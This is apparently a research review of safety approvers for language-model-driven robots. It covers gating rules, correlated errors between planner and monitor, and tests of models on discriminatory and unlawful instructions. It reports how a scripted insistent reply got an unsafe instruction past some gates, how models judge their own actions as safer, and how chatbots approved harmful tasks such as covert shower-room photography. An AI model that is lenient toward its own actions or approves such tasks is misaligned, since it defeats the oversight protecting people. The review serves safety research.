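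If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuses when the probability of "unsafe" is above 60%, and asks a person otherwise. It asks about the unmarked bottle because a modest probability of danger is enough to trigger a question. The instruction isn't ambiguous in Derner's sense, since the robot knows which bottle to carry and where.

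If an operator who is more worried about accidents raises the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100, the 18 in the first inequality becomes 98, and the robot would then ask in the first example too. The rule for refusing stays the same, so the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

### Testing the gate

The formulas work well only if the probabilities put into them are accurate. CATWAY estimates these from eleven calls to a language model. In ten calls, the model votes for one of the four conditions. In the eleventh, it rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model combines the votes and ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted this model on 432 labelled household instructions and left it unchanged for all the tests.

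The tests in November 2026 used three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. They covered 441 new household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark made by other researchers. In the comparison systems, the model either chose a response directly, chose one after reading the table of losses, or wrote a plan whose first step showed whether it would act, ask or refuse. The results in the table are averages over the six configurations.

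| Approver | Mean loss, household | Mean loss, factory and delivery | Mean loss, TRUST-NAV | Clear household tasks executed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 72% |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 92% |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 91% |
| Model's own plan | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 90% |
| Model's own plan with static checker | 0.828 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 89% |

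CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration. In 852 decisions about them, it refused 849 times and asked three times. This is a good result, but it doesn't distinguish CATWAY from the alternatives. The direct prompt executed an unsafe instruction once in 852 decisions, and the prompt that states the losses did so four times before asking any question. These differences from CATWAY could easily be due to chance.

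The lower mean loss therefore has little to do with preventing harm. On the household test, the direct prompt executed no unsafe instructions, so its loss came from other mistakes, such as acting on ambiguous or impossible requests. CATWAY reduces those mistakes by acting less readily. It executed 72% of clear household tasks immediately, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. The total loss is too small for most of the other 28% to have been refusals, so at least half must have led to a question. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the operator agrees that asking a needless question is only a fifth as bad as acting on an ambiguous instruction.

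CATWAY's advantage over the simpler alternatives is also smaller than it looks from the averages, and it is clearest on household tasks like those on which Derner fitted it. A prompt that states the losses needs one model call instead of eleven, and outside the household test CATWAY was significantly better than this prompt for only two of the six configurations. A rule modelled on KnowNo's, which asks the person unless exactly one condition passes the threshold, used the same ten votes as CATWAY and also executed no unsafe instructions. Its household loss was higher, at 0.399, but the two did not differ significantly outside that domain.

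In the last row of the table, a static checker read each plan before the robot could run it. The checker replaced a plan with a refusal if the plan used an undefined skill or location or exceeded a numerical limit, such as a maximum speed. The average loss stayed the same outside the household and rose slightly within it, and the same three unsafe instructions got through. The checker could not assess intent or authority, and it had little left to catch because the models had already declined nearly all the unsafe instructions. The result is evidence against a simple checker of this kind, but it provides little evidence about rules as specific as RoboGuard's.

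All these decisions were about text, and no robot moved. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the calibration data, but drew up the list after seeing some test results, which may have favoured CATWAY a little.

### When every vote agrees

Asking a model the same question ten times is an imperfect way to measure its confidence, because the answers are often unanimous and can still be wrong. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model.

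This caused a strange failure in a version of the gate that used only the vote. To avoid giving any condition a probability of zero, it adds a small number ν to each condition's count. With ten votes, the probability of a condition that received n of them is:

p = (n + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

If all ten votes are for "clear", c is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν) and each of the other three probabilities is ν/(10 + 4ν). The rule for executing then becomes 10 + ν > 25ν, so the robot acts only if ν is below 10/24, or about 0.417. For a given ν, the gate therefore either executes in every case with a unanimous "clear" vote or asks in every such case.

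Derner fitted ν to each model's mistakes on the household instructions. Without reasoning, ν was 0.562 for Claude Haiku and 0.447 for Gemma, and with either model the vote-only gate never executed a clear instruction in any test. Asking a person was partly justified for Gemma in the household, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. For the factory arm and delivery robot, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the gate still asked every time. A slightly different sample of household instructions could have given Gemma a ν that let the gate execute some clear instructions.

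Adding the three ratings fixes this, because two instructions with the same unanimous vote can now receive different probabilities. For the factory arm and the delivery robot, CATWAY executed between 89% and 100% of the instructions that a model had unanimously called clear. It is useful to monitor how often users simply confirm what they said, because a robot that keeps getting this answer probably has the wrong threshold for its new setting.

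### The decision after the reply

After a question, CATWAY adds the reply to the instruction and estimates the four probabilities again. This time it can only execute or refuse. Executing has the lower expected loss when 5a + 3i + 20u < 4c + 3a, which simplifies to:

4c > 2a + 3i + 20u

This test is much easier to pass than the first one. If the only doubt is between clear and unsafe, the probability of "clear" has to exceed 5/6, or 83%, whereas the first decision required 95%. In the second worked example, the robot asked. Even if the reply doesn't change the probabilities, the robot now goes ahead, because it no longer has the option of asking and the left-hand side (3.52) exceeds the right-hand side (1.17).

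A person who insists might therefore get an unsafe instruction through. Derner partly allows for this by assigning a loss of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction. This equals the loss for one question plus a one-in-twenty chance of later executing the instruction, at a loss of 20. The tests included a scripted reply for this situation, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY refused all three unsafe instructions it had asked about, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A version of CATWAY that uses only two model calls executed one unsafe instruction after this reply, and so did the prompt that states the losses. It would be safer to treat a bare confirmation as no answer, and to refuse unless the reply settles the doubt that prompted the question.

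That would require a better question than the one used in every scripted test exchange, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" This question works for an ambiguous instruction, where the person can name the object they meant. But someone who wants a bottle taken to the bedroom could truthfully reply "exactly what I said" without mentioning what is in it. SafeGate's question is more useful here because the system bases it on the missing fact. The two designs could be combined, using SafeGate's analysis to write the question and CATWAY's losses to determine whether it is worth asking.

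The reply must also come from someone with the knowledge and authority to give it. Derner counts an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe, but the scripted replies don't identify the speaker, so a visitor could in principle confirm an action that a resident would have refused. AuthGuard-R's signed missions would solve this problem.

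## Whether the approver is independent of the planner

An approver, whether a set of rules, a second model or a person, is useful only if it catches the planner's mistakes. Making it a separate component doesn't ensure this. If both the planner and the approver mistake a bottle of drain cleaner for water, the robot is no safer than with the planner alone.

### How often both fail

Suppose the planner proposes something unsafe in a share u of tasks, and the approver would overlook the danger in a share m. If the two errors are independent, both occur in a share um of tasks. If u and m are both 0.1, both errors occur in 1% of tasks.

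Errors that tend to fall on the same tasks have a positive correlation, c. For two yes-or-no events, the definition of correlation gives:

P(both fail) = um + c√(u(1 − u)m(1 − m))

With u = m = 0.1, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises joint failure by 4.5 percentage points, from 1% to 5.5%.

| Correlation c | Tasks where both fail | Planner's mistakes that the approver catches |
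|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a robot's owner. An approver that misses 10% of hazards overall may miss more than half of the hazards that its own planner creates. The tests of PROTEA and EMBGuard used prepared plans with no live planner, so they estimate m but not c.

The approver's accuracy matters too, because the two components can't fail together more often than the approver fails. If u is 10%, an approver that misses 2% of hazards limits joint failure to 2%, however strong the correlation, while a fully independent approver that misses 30% has a joint failure rate of 3%.

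### Four things to separate

Liu and colleagues compare using a separate approver to privilege separation in computer security, where one component proposes an action and another authorizes it. They warn that a language-model judge may share the planner's vulnerabilities if both use the same model, similar prompts or the same source of information about the world. A designer can separate the approver from the planner in four ways, each of which removes a different failure.

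| What is separate | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Blind spots peculiar to the planner's model, and leniency towards its own work | Mistakes that many models make |
| Instructions seen | A user persuading both components with the same words | Misjudging a plan because its purpose is unknown |
| Account of the world | One mislabelled object misleading both | Misjudging a hazard that both accounts describe correctly |
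| Authority to act | The planner ignoring a correct objection | A dangerous plan to which the approver doesn't object |

In many designs, the approver is only partly independent of the planner. SAFER's safety agent, for example, is a separate model with its own instructions, but it has no veto. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed architecture for language-model agents, requires both a separate checker and a controller that enforces the checker's verdicts. Without that enforcement, the planner can go ahead with a rejected plan.

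### A model checking its own work

The simplest approver is another call to the planner's own model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action as safer when they believed they had taken it than when the same action had a neutral attribution. The effect was strongest when the model had just generated the action itself.

A model can still accept most of its own wrong answers when it reviews them in a fresh conversation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, with the source hidden. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were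 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own.

Jin and colleagues then hid the wrong answers and had the models solve the problems again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the models reading the image the same way twice, which hiding the first answer can't correct. Medical images are a hard test, though, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general benchmarks.

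Asking a narrower question worked better. In their method, the model finds a visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then a new call to the model checks for that feature without seeing either answer, and the result determines the verdict. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only kept the judgement independent of the proposed answer. A robot's approver might likewise do better if asked "is there anything in the frying pan?" rather than "is this plan safe?"

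Afoud and Wu explain that a judge using the same model and tool outputs as the planner is least reliable where the planner is least reliable, so its agreement adds no information and its disagreement rests on no independent evidence. In their pilot, a small model answered questions that required four linked facts from a set of documents. When the same model judged the plans, it rejected all five plans because they did not guarantee facts that only a later search could supply. Simple programmed checks produced eight of the nine corrections in the study.

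They suggest two better judges. One is a stronger model, which is affordable because it would run only once or twice per subtask, while the weaker model runs seven to thirteen times. The other is a better-informed judge, which answers only questions for which ordinary software supplies the evidence, such as whether a passage supports an answer. It can't detect a failure unless the software has already flagged a possible one.

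The pilot is weak evidence for either design. It had only five questions and 47 runs, involved no robots, and tested neither proposed judge. The versions with checks also had extra controls against repeated actions, which could explain much of their improvement.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide better support for a strong outside judge in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Answers improved most when a model from another family checked them, and least when a model checked its own. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The household results for SafeBranch fit this pattern, since self-verification barely helped and an outside critic helped a lot.

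### Different models, similar mistakes

Using another company's model as the approver reduces leniency, but it doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, whereas random choice would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

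Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This complicates the case for a stronger judge, since it may miss fewer hazards overall, but more of those it does miss may be ones that a strong planner also misses.

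Adding more models may not help much if they vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving each model a veto would let a single model that detects a hazard stop the robot, but any model's false alarm would stop it too.

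Some reported correlations between models' errors are higher than a robot designer should expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three vendors. Two forecasters who both reasonably give an event a 30% chance will make identical "errors" if it happens, which raises the correlation. A hazard in a kitchen is usually visible, so unpredictable events should account for less of the correlation between a planner's errors and an approver's.

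Designers may be able to choose models that fail together less often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a compression program to measure how much structure the outputs of 38 models shared, beyond similar character frequencies, and compared this with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The pairs that differed most in structure scored 0.086 on a measure of shared wrong answers, still above the chance level of zero, while the most similar pairs scored 0.167. Differences in what the outputs meant had almost no effect on this score.

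The closest evidence on approvers comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested gates for software agents on 1,119 proposed actions. The gates should have blocked 560 of these, such as commands that would delete a database. Two language-model judges from one vendor each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

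Pairing rules with a judge worked much better. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the same judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. But the rules missed 52.9% on a set of mainly cloud-computing actions that they did not target.

Yang also shows why choosing an approver by its individual score is a mistake. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but it caught no additional action that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules were good at catching. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on the measure of difficulty, came from actions that were hard for all of them. Adding judges would therefore leave much of the correlation in place.

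Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different vendors, which seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues had models check answers that they or other models had written, so using a judge from a different family removed the leniency a judge shows towards its own work. Yang's judges assessed a fixed set of prepared actions, which left little room for that leniency. Together, the results suggest choosing the planner and the approver from different families, then adding rules before adding a third model. It is uncertain how well this carries over to robots, because text-matching rules suit typed commands better than physical hazards such as a watering can held above a power strip.

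### One world model for both

All these components may still use the same description of the room. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, finds that formal checkers typically depend on an accurate world model, as RoboGuard does. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal verifier to steer a planner while it writes, and its verifier likewise does not cover perception failures.

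If the planner and approver share a world model, errors in that model can make both fail at once, and adding approvers that use the same model won't prevent this. Suppose that in 2% of tasks the model contains an error that makes both components accept a dangerous plan, and that in the other 98% each fails 10% of the time, independently. Both then fail in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, of tasks, compared with 1% without the shared errors. A second independent approver reading the same world model would reduce the rate at which all the components fail to about 2.1%, but no number of approvers could bring it below 2%.

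*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that clearly shows this dependence. Software turns the robot's map into a simulation and runs the plan there, and a GPT-5 judge compares the state before and after. Feedback from the simulation and the judge raised the share of successful plans by about 39 percentage points, averaged over three planners. In one test, the researchers relabelled a plastic toy in the map as a bomb, and the judge treated it as a bomb, which was correct given the map. If a map labelled a real hazard as a toy, the simulation would contain a toy and the judge would have no reason to reject the plan.

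An approver with an accurate map can still make mistakes if it reads the plan too literally. "Go to the laboratory" names only a destination, but the route may cross a construction area. *GARV* (2026) uses the map to expand each command into the places the robot would pass through. In all 12 cases designed to contain a hidden crossing, a monitor accepted the plan as written and rejected the expanded version. Because the cases were designed this way, they show that this error can happen but not how often it does. Expansion can't help if the map omits the construction area.

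The approver needs evidence from another source to lower the floor. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the source of each fact and comparing facts across sensors and over time. In the bottle errand, the approver could read the label in a new picture taken at the fridge instead of relying on the map. One argument for keeping a single shared map is that two maps will sometimes differ for harmless reasons, such as when one doesn't yet show that a person has left the room. An approver that blocked the plan at every difference would be a nuisance, but it could look again before deciding. If no camera can settle the question, as with an unmarked bottle, a person has to provide the independent evidence.

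### The cost of isolation

Because RoboGuard's rule-writing model doesn't receive the user's instructions, nobody can use them to manipulate it, but the model also can't distinguish a helpful purpose from a harmful one.

Supporters of isolation can reply that a person who wants to misuse the robot will give an innocent reason, and an approver that relies on stated reasons will sometimes accept a false one. This argument is strong for robots in public places, where strangers can speak to them. In a home, most requests are honest, so an approver that can't take purpose into account will refuse many legitimate ones to prevent rare abuse. It also can't detect when a physically harmless plan does something the user never asked for, such as taking a parcel to the wrong person.

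One compromise gives the approver the user's request but withholds the planner's explanation for its plan. PerceptTwin's judge receives the request and the results of the planner's actions, so it could detect that a pepper was on top of a cooler when the user wanted it inside. It also still objected to using a knife near a person when the prompt contained a false reassurance about the knife. RuleGraph also withholds the planner's explanation from its judge. Withholding the explanation probably loses little, because any fact in it that bears on safety can go into the world model with its source, where the approver can check it.

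The user's request can still manipulate the approver. Gauthier and colleagues assume that users can't tamper with the judge, but this is hard to guarantee when the judge's input includes the users' own words. With AuthGuard-R's signed missions, an approver can read only the mission's set fields, which state what the operator authorised and leave no room for free-form persuasion. These fields don't explain why the operator wants the task done.

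Independence can also increase refusals. If two approvers each block 10% of safe tasks, they block 10% between them when their false alarms coincide, but 19% when the alarms are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that refusals partly overlapped in a set of chatbot safeguards. When each safeguard was tested separately, the strictest refused 39% of harmless prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one. If the refusals had been independent, that 60% would have been 81%. When the researchers combined the safeguards into a working stack, it refused 83%, because the safeguards affected one another. An approver that differs more from the others may catch more of what they miss, but it is also likely to refuse safe tasks that they would have allowed.

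## Screening for social harm

An approver can be fully independent of the planner and still lack a good standard for judging social harm. People agree much less about when a robot may enter a bedroom or look in somebody's bag than about whether a kitchen fire is bad, which nearly everyone accepts. The answer often depends on who is asking and who has consented. SafeGate's category for psychological hazards prompts a model to check for such harm but doesn't specify how much is too much.

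### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Applied to the bottle errand, they look like this:

| Condition | Question in the bottle errand | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to fetch and hand over a bottle? | Its list of skills |
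| Ability | Is the arm working, and is the bottle within reach? | Its sensors |
| Priority and timing | Is the robot busy with something more urgent? | Its task list |
| Social role | May this speaker send the robot into that bedroom? | A record of who can order what |
| Permissibility | Would taking this bottle to this person break a norm? | The bottle's contents, the person's condition and wishes, and some standard |

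The first three rows concern the robot, and engineers have handled refusals of that kind for years. Briggs and Scheutz turned the last two into a rule for adopting a goal:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if a social role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. A supervisor's wishes oblige the robot, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. The robot may decline any goal that could harm an agent, including itself.

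An order from a visitor with no role creates no obligation, so the robot would not run the bottle errand. An order from a resident does create one, but the robot could still decline to deliver an unmarked bottle if somebody had written a rule that such bottles may be harmful. Harm is the only ground for declining in the published example, so the robot would have no ground to refuse an errand that meant walking in on someone getting dressed. AuthGuard-R's signed missions would establish that the resident gave the order, but not that the person in the bedroom agreed to it.

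In the demonstration, a small humanoid near the edge of a surface refused to walk forward because it detected no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it and repeated the order, the robot obeyed. A refusal that new information can reverse is much more useful than a permanent one. But the robot had no way to test the promise, and a speaker could just as easily overcome a refusal to enter the bedroom by claiming that the person inside had agreed.

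### Why a list of forbidden acts is not enough

The role and permissibility conditions are hard to reduce to a list, because the same act can be fine or seriously wrong depending on the situation. The table gives four examples, two from *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* and two from *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a review by Briggs, Williams and colleagues.

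| Act | Acceptable | Wrong | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show someone a photo and say that all will be safe if they pay $200 | An art gallery selling the photo | An office, where it sounds like blackmail | Place |
| Move a wheelchair into a corner | The user asked for it | The user did not agree and is now stranded | Consent |
| Fetch a plank for a floor | It comes from the builder's own pile | It comes from the neighbour's fence | Ownership |
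| Follow a care-home resident to their room | The robot is free to help | The robot's duty is to stay in the common area | The robot's role |

A formal rule can include the missing condition. In temporal logic, G(move(wheelchair) → agreed(user)) allows the robot to move the wheelchair only when its user has agreed. But like the rule about metal in the microwave, it works only if the robot's world model records the relevant fact, in this case whether the user has agreed.

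Briggs and colleagues get the condition wrong when they suggest that the robot could have assumed it had consent to take a plank if the builder had asked for one "from the fence next door". That wording shows what the builder wants, but the fence belongs to the neighbour, who may know nothing about the request.

### Testing models for discrimination

A language model could in principle handle these distinctions without a written rule for each. *LLM-Driven Robots*, by Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt, Masoumeh Mansouri and Martim Brandão, tested whether models can. It appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025, but the models it tested date from 2023 or earlier.

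The discrimination tests were run on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B. Azeem and colleagues used a common method for choosing robot actions, in which the model receives the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to each possible ending. For a security robot, for example, the model assigns probabilities to "low", "medium" and "high" as the risk level of "a deaf person". The researchers varied the descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Some tasks required a value for one person, such as how far away to stand, how much to trust them or how urgently to rescue them. Others required a choice between two people, such as whom to help with luggage or whom to ask for help with cooking. The researchers swapped the order of the two people and averaged the results, so that a preference for whoever came first would not count as bias.

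Both models treated people differently in ways that matched familiar prejudices:

- Mistral's most likely facial expression was disgust for people described as Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish, and fear for an Arab person. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind, mute and paralysed people.
- GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in manufacturing work.
- GPT-3.5 confidently predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani one, although the first word is an often offensive name for the same people.
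- When choosing whom to ask for help with a heavy box, GPT-3.5 gave nondisabled people a probability 0.98 higher, on average, than disabled people. For cooking dinner the gap was 0.67, even though many of the disabilities have no bearing on cooking.

The differences didn't always favour the dominant group. GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to people described as white or able-bodied. Mistral treated groups more equally overall.

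The prompts always mentioned the person's identity and never let the model decline to judge, so the test shows what a model does when a designer supplies this information. Leaving identity out of the prompts would remove much of the problem, but an assistive robot sometimes needs to know about a disability or an allergy, and it may pick up other details about the person's identity from conversation or its camera.

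An approver that examines one plan at a time would have trouble catching this kind of harm. A plan to stand two metres from an autistic person looks safe, and is discriminatory only because the robot stands closer to everyone else. The approver would need to compare plans, perhaps by changing the description of the person and requesting a new plan. If the plan changed for no good reason, the approver could object. This comparison would add at least one planner call to each check, so it may suit testing before release better than daily use.

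### Testing models on unlawful instructions

Azeem and colleagues tested harmful instructions on four chatbots available in December 2023. They wrote 31 harmful tasks based on a list of ways to use data against people, including theft, blackmail, intimidation and sexual predation. They also wrote ordinary household and office tasks. Each chatbot rated how difficult the tasks would be for a robot, from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In a second version of the prompt, it also rated each task acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers ran each version once per chatbot.

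| Failure | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible, both prompts | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The top row is the best evidence about approval. Azeem and colleagues also count a "feasible" rating as a form of approval, but a chatbot could rate a theft as physically possible and still refuse to help with it. The impossible tasks were ones like picking out criminals by their appearance, where a robot could only make guesses, probably based on prejudice.

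All four chatbots accepted the task of taking a mobility aid away from its user. They rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two of them accepted a plain description of such an act, taking photographs of a shower room at regular intervals. This is a serious weakness for a robot, because people usually describe what they want done without naming the offence. A plan is also a plain description, so an approver that recognised only the labels would miss the same harms.

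Asking whether a task was acceptable reduced the share of wrong decisions from about a fifth to about an eighth, which modestly supports having a separate step that only judges acceptability. The question seems to have roughly halved the number of harmful tasks approved and led to a few more refusals of ordinary ones. ChatGPT and HuggingChat, which approved the most harmful tasks, never refused an ordinary one.

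Azeem and colleagues treat a single failure as enough to call a system unsafe. *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (The Robot Report, 2025) describes their call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. In the article, Azeem argues that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

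Independent testing seems well justified, since a developer has an interest in passing its own model. The zero-failure rule is harder to apply. With enough test cases, every learned approver would fail it, so a certifier would still have to decide which failures matter most and how often to allow them. Azeem and colleagues accept that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a robot safe.

### What newer tests show

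The models in that study are several generations behind today's planners, so its failure counts are weak evidence about GPT-6 or Gemini 4. However, newer tests suggest that the general difficulty persisted in later models. Zhang and colleagues found with DESPITE that more recent models still had disproportionate trouble avoiding social dangers.

*EgoNormia* (2025) uses first-person videos to test whether vision-language models understand physical social norms, the mostly unwritten rules for how to act around other people. The models did worse than humans, even though they were good at recognising what was in the scene. Most of their mistakes were about which norms made sense in the situation and which should take priority. For example, a robot at a bedroom door might know that it should knock and wait, and that it should hurry to someone who has fallen, but misjudge which norm takes priority.

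Retrieving relevant examples from the benchmark improved the models' judgements, including on unfamiliar kinds of video. This is encouraging for approvers such as RoboSafe, which already retrieves similar cases. However, the clips all come from one video collection, and the test leaves out sound, so it can't include cues such as someone calling "don't come in" through the door.

Neither benchmark repeats the discrimination tests. A robot using a newer model might behave better in general and still keep further away from some people than from others.

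### Checking what an instruction takes for granted

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, who are a different team from DESPITE's, approach the problem through the assumptions behind an instruction. "Go in and talk to them" assumes that the people in the room don't mind an interruption. A world-state mismatch (WSM) exists when the instruction depends on some condition φ that the person takes to be true but the robot's evidence doesn't support:

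sat_h(φ) = 1 and sat_r(φ) = 0

Here sat_h is 1 if the condition holds in the world as the person assumes it to be, and sat_r is 1 if the robot's own world model supports it. The system looks for mismatches before the robot does anything irreversible:

1. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the instruction's assumptions, suggests which types of mismatch might apply and requests evidence for each.
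2. The robot collects the evidence from its sensors, its record of past actions, connected household devices, and any rules about roles or permissions.
3. A second call to the model discards the suggestions that the evidence doesn't support and explains the rest.
4. If several mismatches remain, software picks the main one, putting safety first, then social norms, then conflicts between users, then efficiency.

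A severe mismatch leads to a refusal and a safer suggestion. Otherwise the repair depends on the type:

| Mismatch | Example from the tests | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The toy is too big for the cup | Check again, then adapt the plan |
| Order of steps | The robot has not yet picked up the toy it must put on a shelf | Add the missing step |
| Logic of the task | Water on a fire near live electricity | Explain the problem and offer other ways to reach the goal |
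| Social norm | A "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door | Ask for permission |
| Conflict between users | A parent wants the television off and a child wants it on | Suggest a compromise, apply a household rule or refer the matter to someone in authority |

The evaluation had ten scenes with five trials each. Three annotators, who did not know the system's answers, labelled the correct type of mismatch and the correct repair. The system matched their label for the type in 44 of the 50 trials and for the repair in 42. The language model alone, without gathering evidence, matched the type in 23 trials and the repair in 22.

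The system did worse on social cases, giving the expected response in 15 of 20 trials on norms and conflicts, compared with 29 of 30 on physical, sequence and logic problems. It responded correctly to the "Do Not Disturb" sign in all five trials and to photographs of strangers in four of five. It succeeded in three of five trials on the dispute over the television, and in three of five on a dispute between a doctor who wanted to continue a treatment and a patient who wanted to stop.

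A separate text-only test shows how much the system relies on recorded social facts. Across six scenes, it identified the mismatch in 58 of 60 trials with data from connected devices and in 10 of 60 without it. For the private room, the score fell from ten out of ten to zero. The data from a smart door sign, a lock and a calendar indicated that the room was private, so the model had little left to judge, but few bedrooms have such a sign.

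Read strictly, the definition counts anything the robot can't confirm as a mismatch. A robot would then ask permission at almost every bedroom door, because households rarely record consent. Nearly all the scenes contained a mismatch by design, so the evaluation is a poor measure of how often the system would interrupt a harmless errand.

### Whose standard

The dispute between doctor and patient also raises the question of whose wishes should count in which decisions, and better evidence can't answer it. A system that ranked people by role might put the doctor first, but a competent adult can normally refuse treatment. Somebody has to settle this question before the robot can apply the rule.

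People may disagree even about minor requests. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot teaches two people a board game. While one player is out of the room, the other asks the robot for a hint about how to win. In earlier unpublished tests, people's ratings of this request were spread almost evenly from impermissible to permissible. They objected much more to asking the robot to look for money in the absent player's wallet.

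If half the people in a house would allow the hint and half would not, any decision the approver makes will be wrong by somebody's standard, and a more accurate model won't help. This disagreement is hard to see in tests, which tend to give each case one correct answer. The WSM annotators, for example, settled their disagreements through discussion. Azeem and colleagues listed a practical joke, rearranging the keys on somebody's keyboard, as an acceptable task, while acknowledging that some people would find it distasteful. Norms and their relative importance also differ between cultures, although Briggs and colleagues cite evidence of similar expectations in some life-and-death dilemmas.

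Letting the robot's owner set the standard works for board games but can be dangerous in other matters. Azeem and colleagues point out that an abuser could use a household robot to watch or intimidate a partner, and the abuser may well be the owner. It would be safer to fix the rules for serious harms on which people largely agree, such as secret photography or taking away a wheelchair, and let households choose the rest. For actions involving a bedroom or a person's body, the approver should check for the consent of the person affected, who is often not the one giving the command.

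### Questions that imply willingness

Asking a question when consent or intent is unclear can itself do some harm. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, tested this with 60 people recruited online. Participants read about two important laboratory computers and a robot with some ethical training. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and whether the robot would think so. One group then imagined telling the robot to "inspect the computer", and the other to "destroy the computer". In both cases, the robot asked whether it should do this to the one on the left or the right. Both groups then answered the same two questions again.

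Participants who read about destruction became more likely to think the robot would find it permissible and to find it permissible themselves. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference, were about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for the participants' own. The control group makes it unlikely that the effect came from clarifying questions in general or from answering twice. But the participants only read a short text, and Jackson and Williams note that some may have inferred the computers weren't important after all.

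The problem arises because many robots ask as soon as they find an ambiguity, before any check on whether the action is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, reversed the order. Their software simulates each possible meaning of the order and discards those that are forbidden or impossible:

- If several meanings remain, the robot asks about those only.
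- If one remains, the robot announces that it is assuming this meaning and goes ahead.
- If none remains, the robot explains why it can't do any of them.

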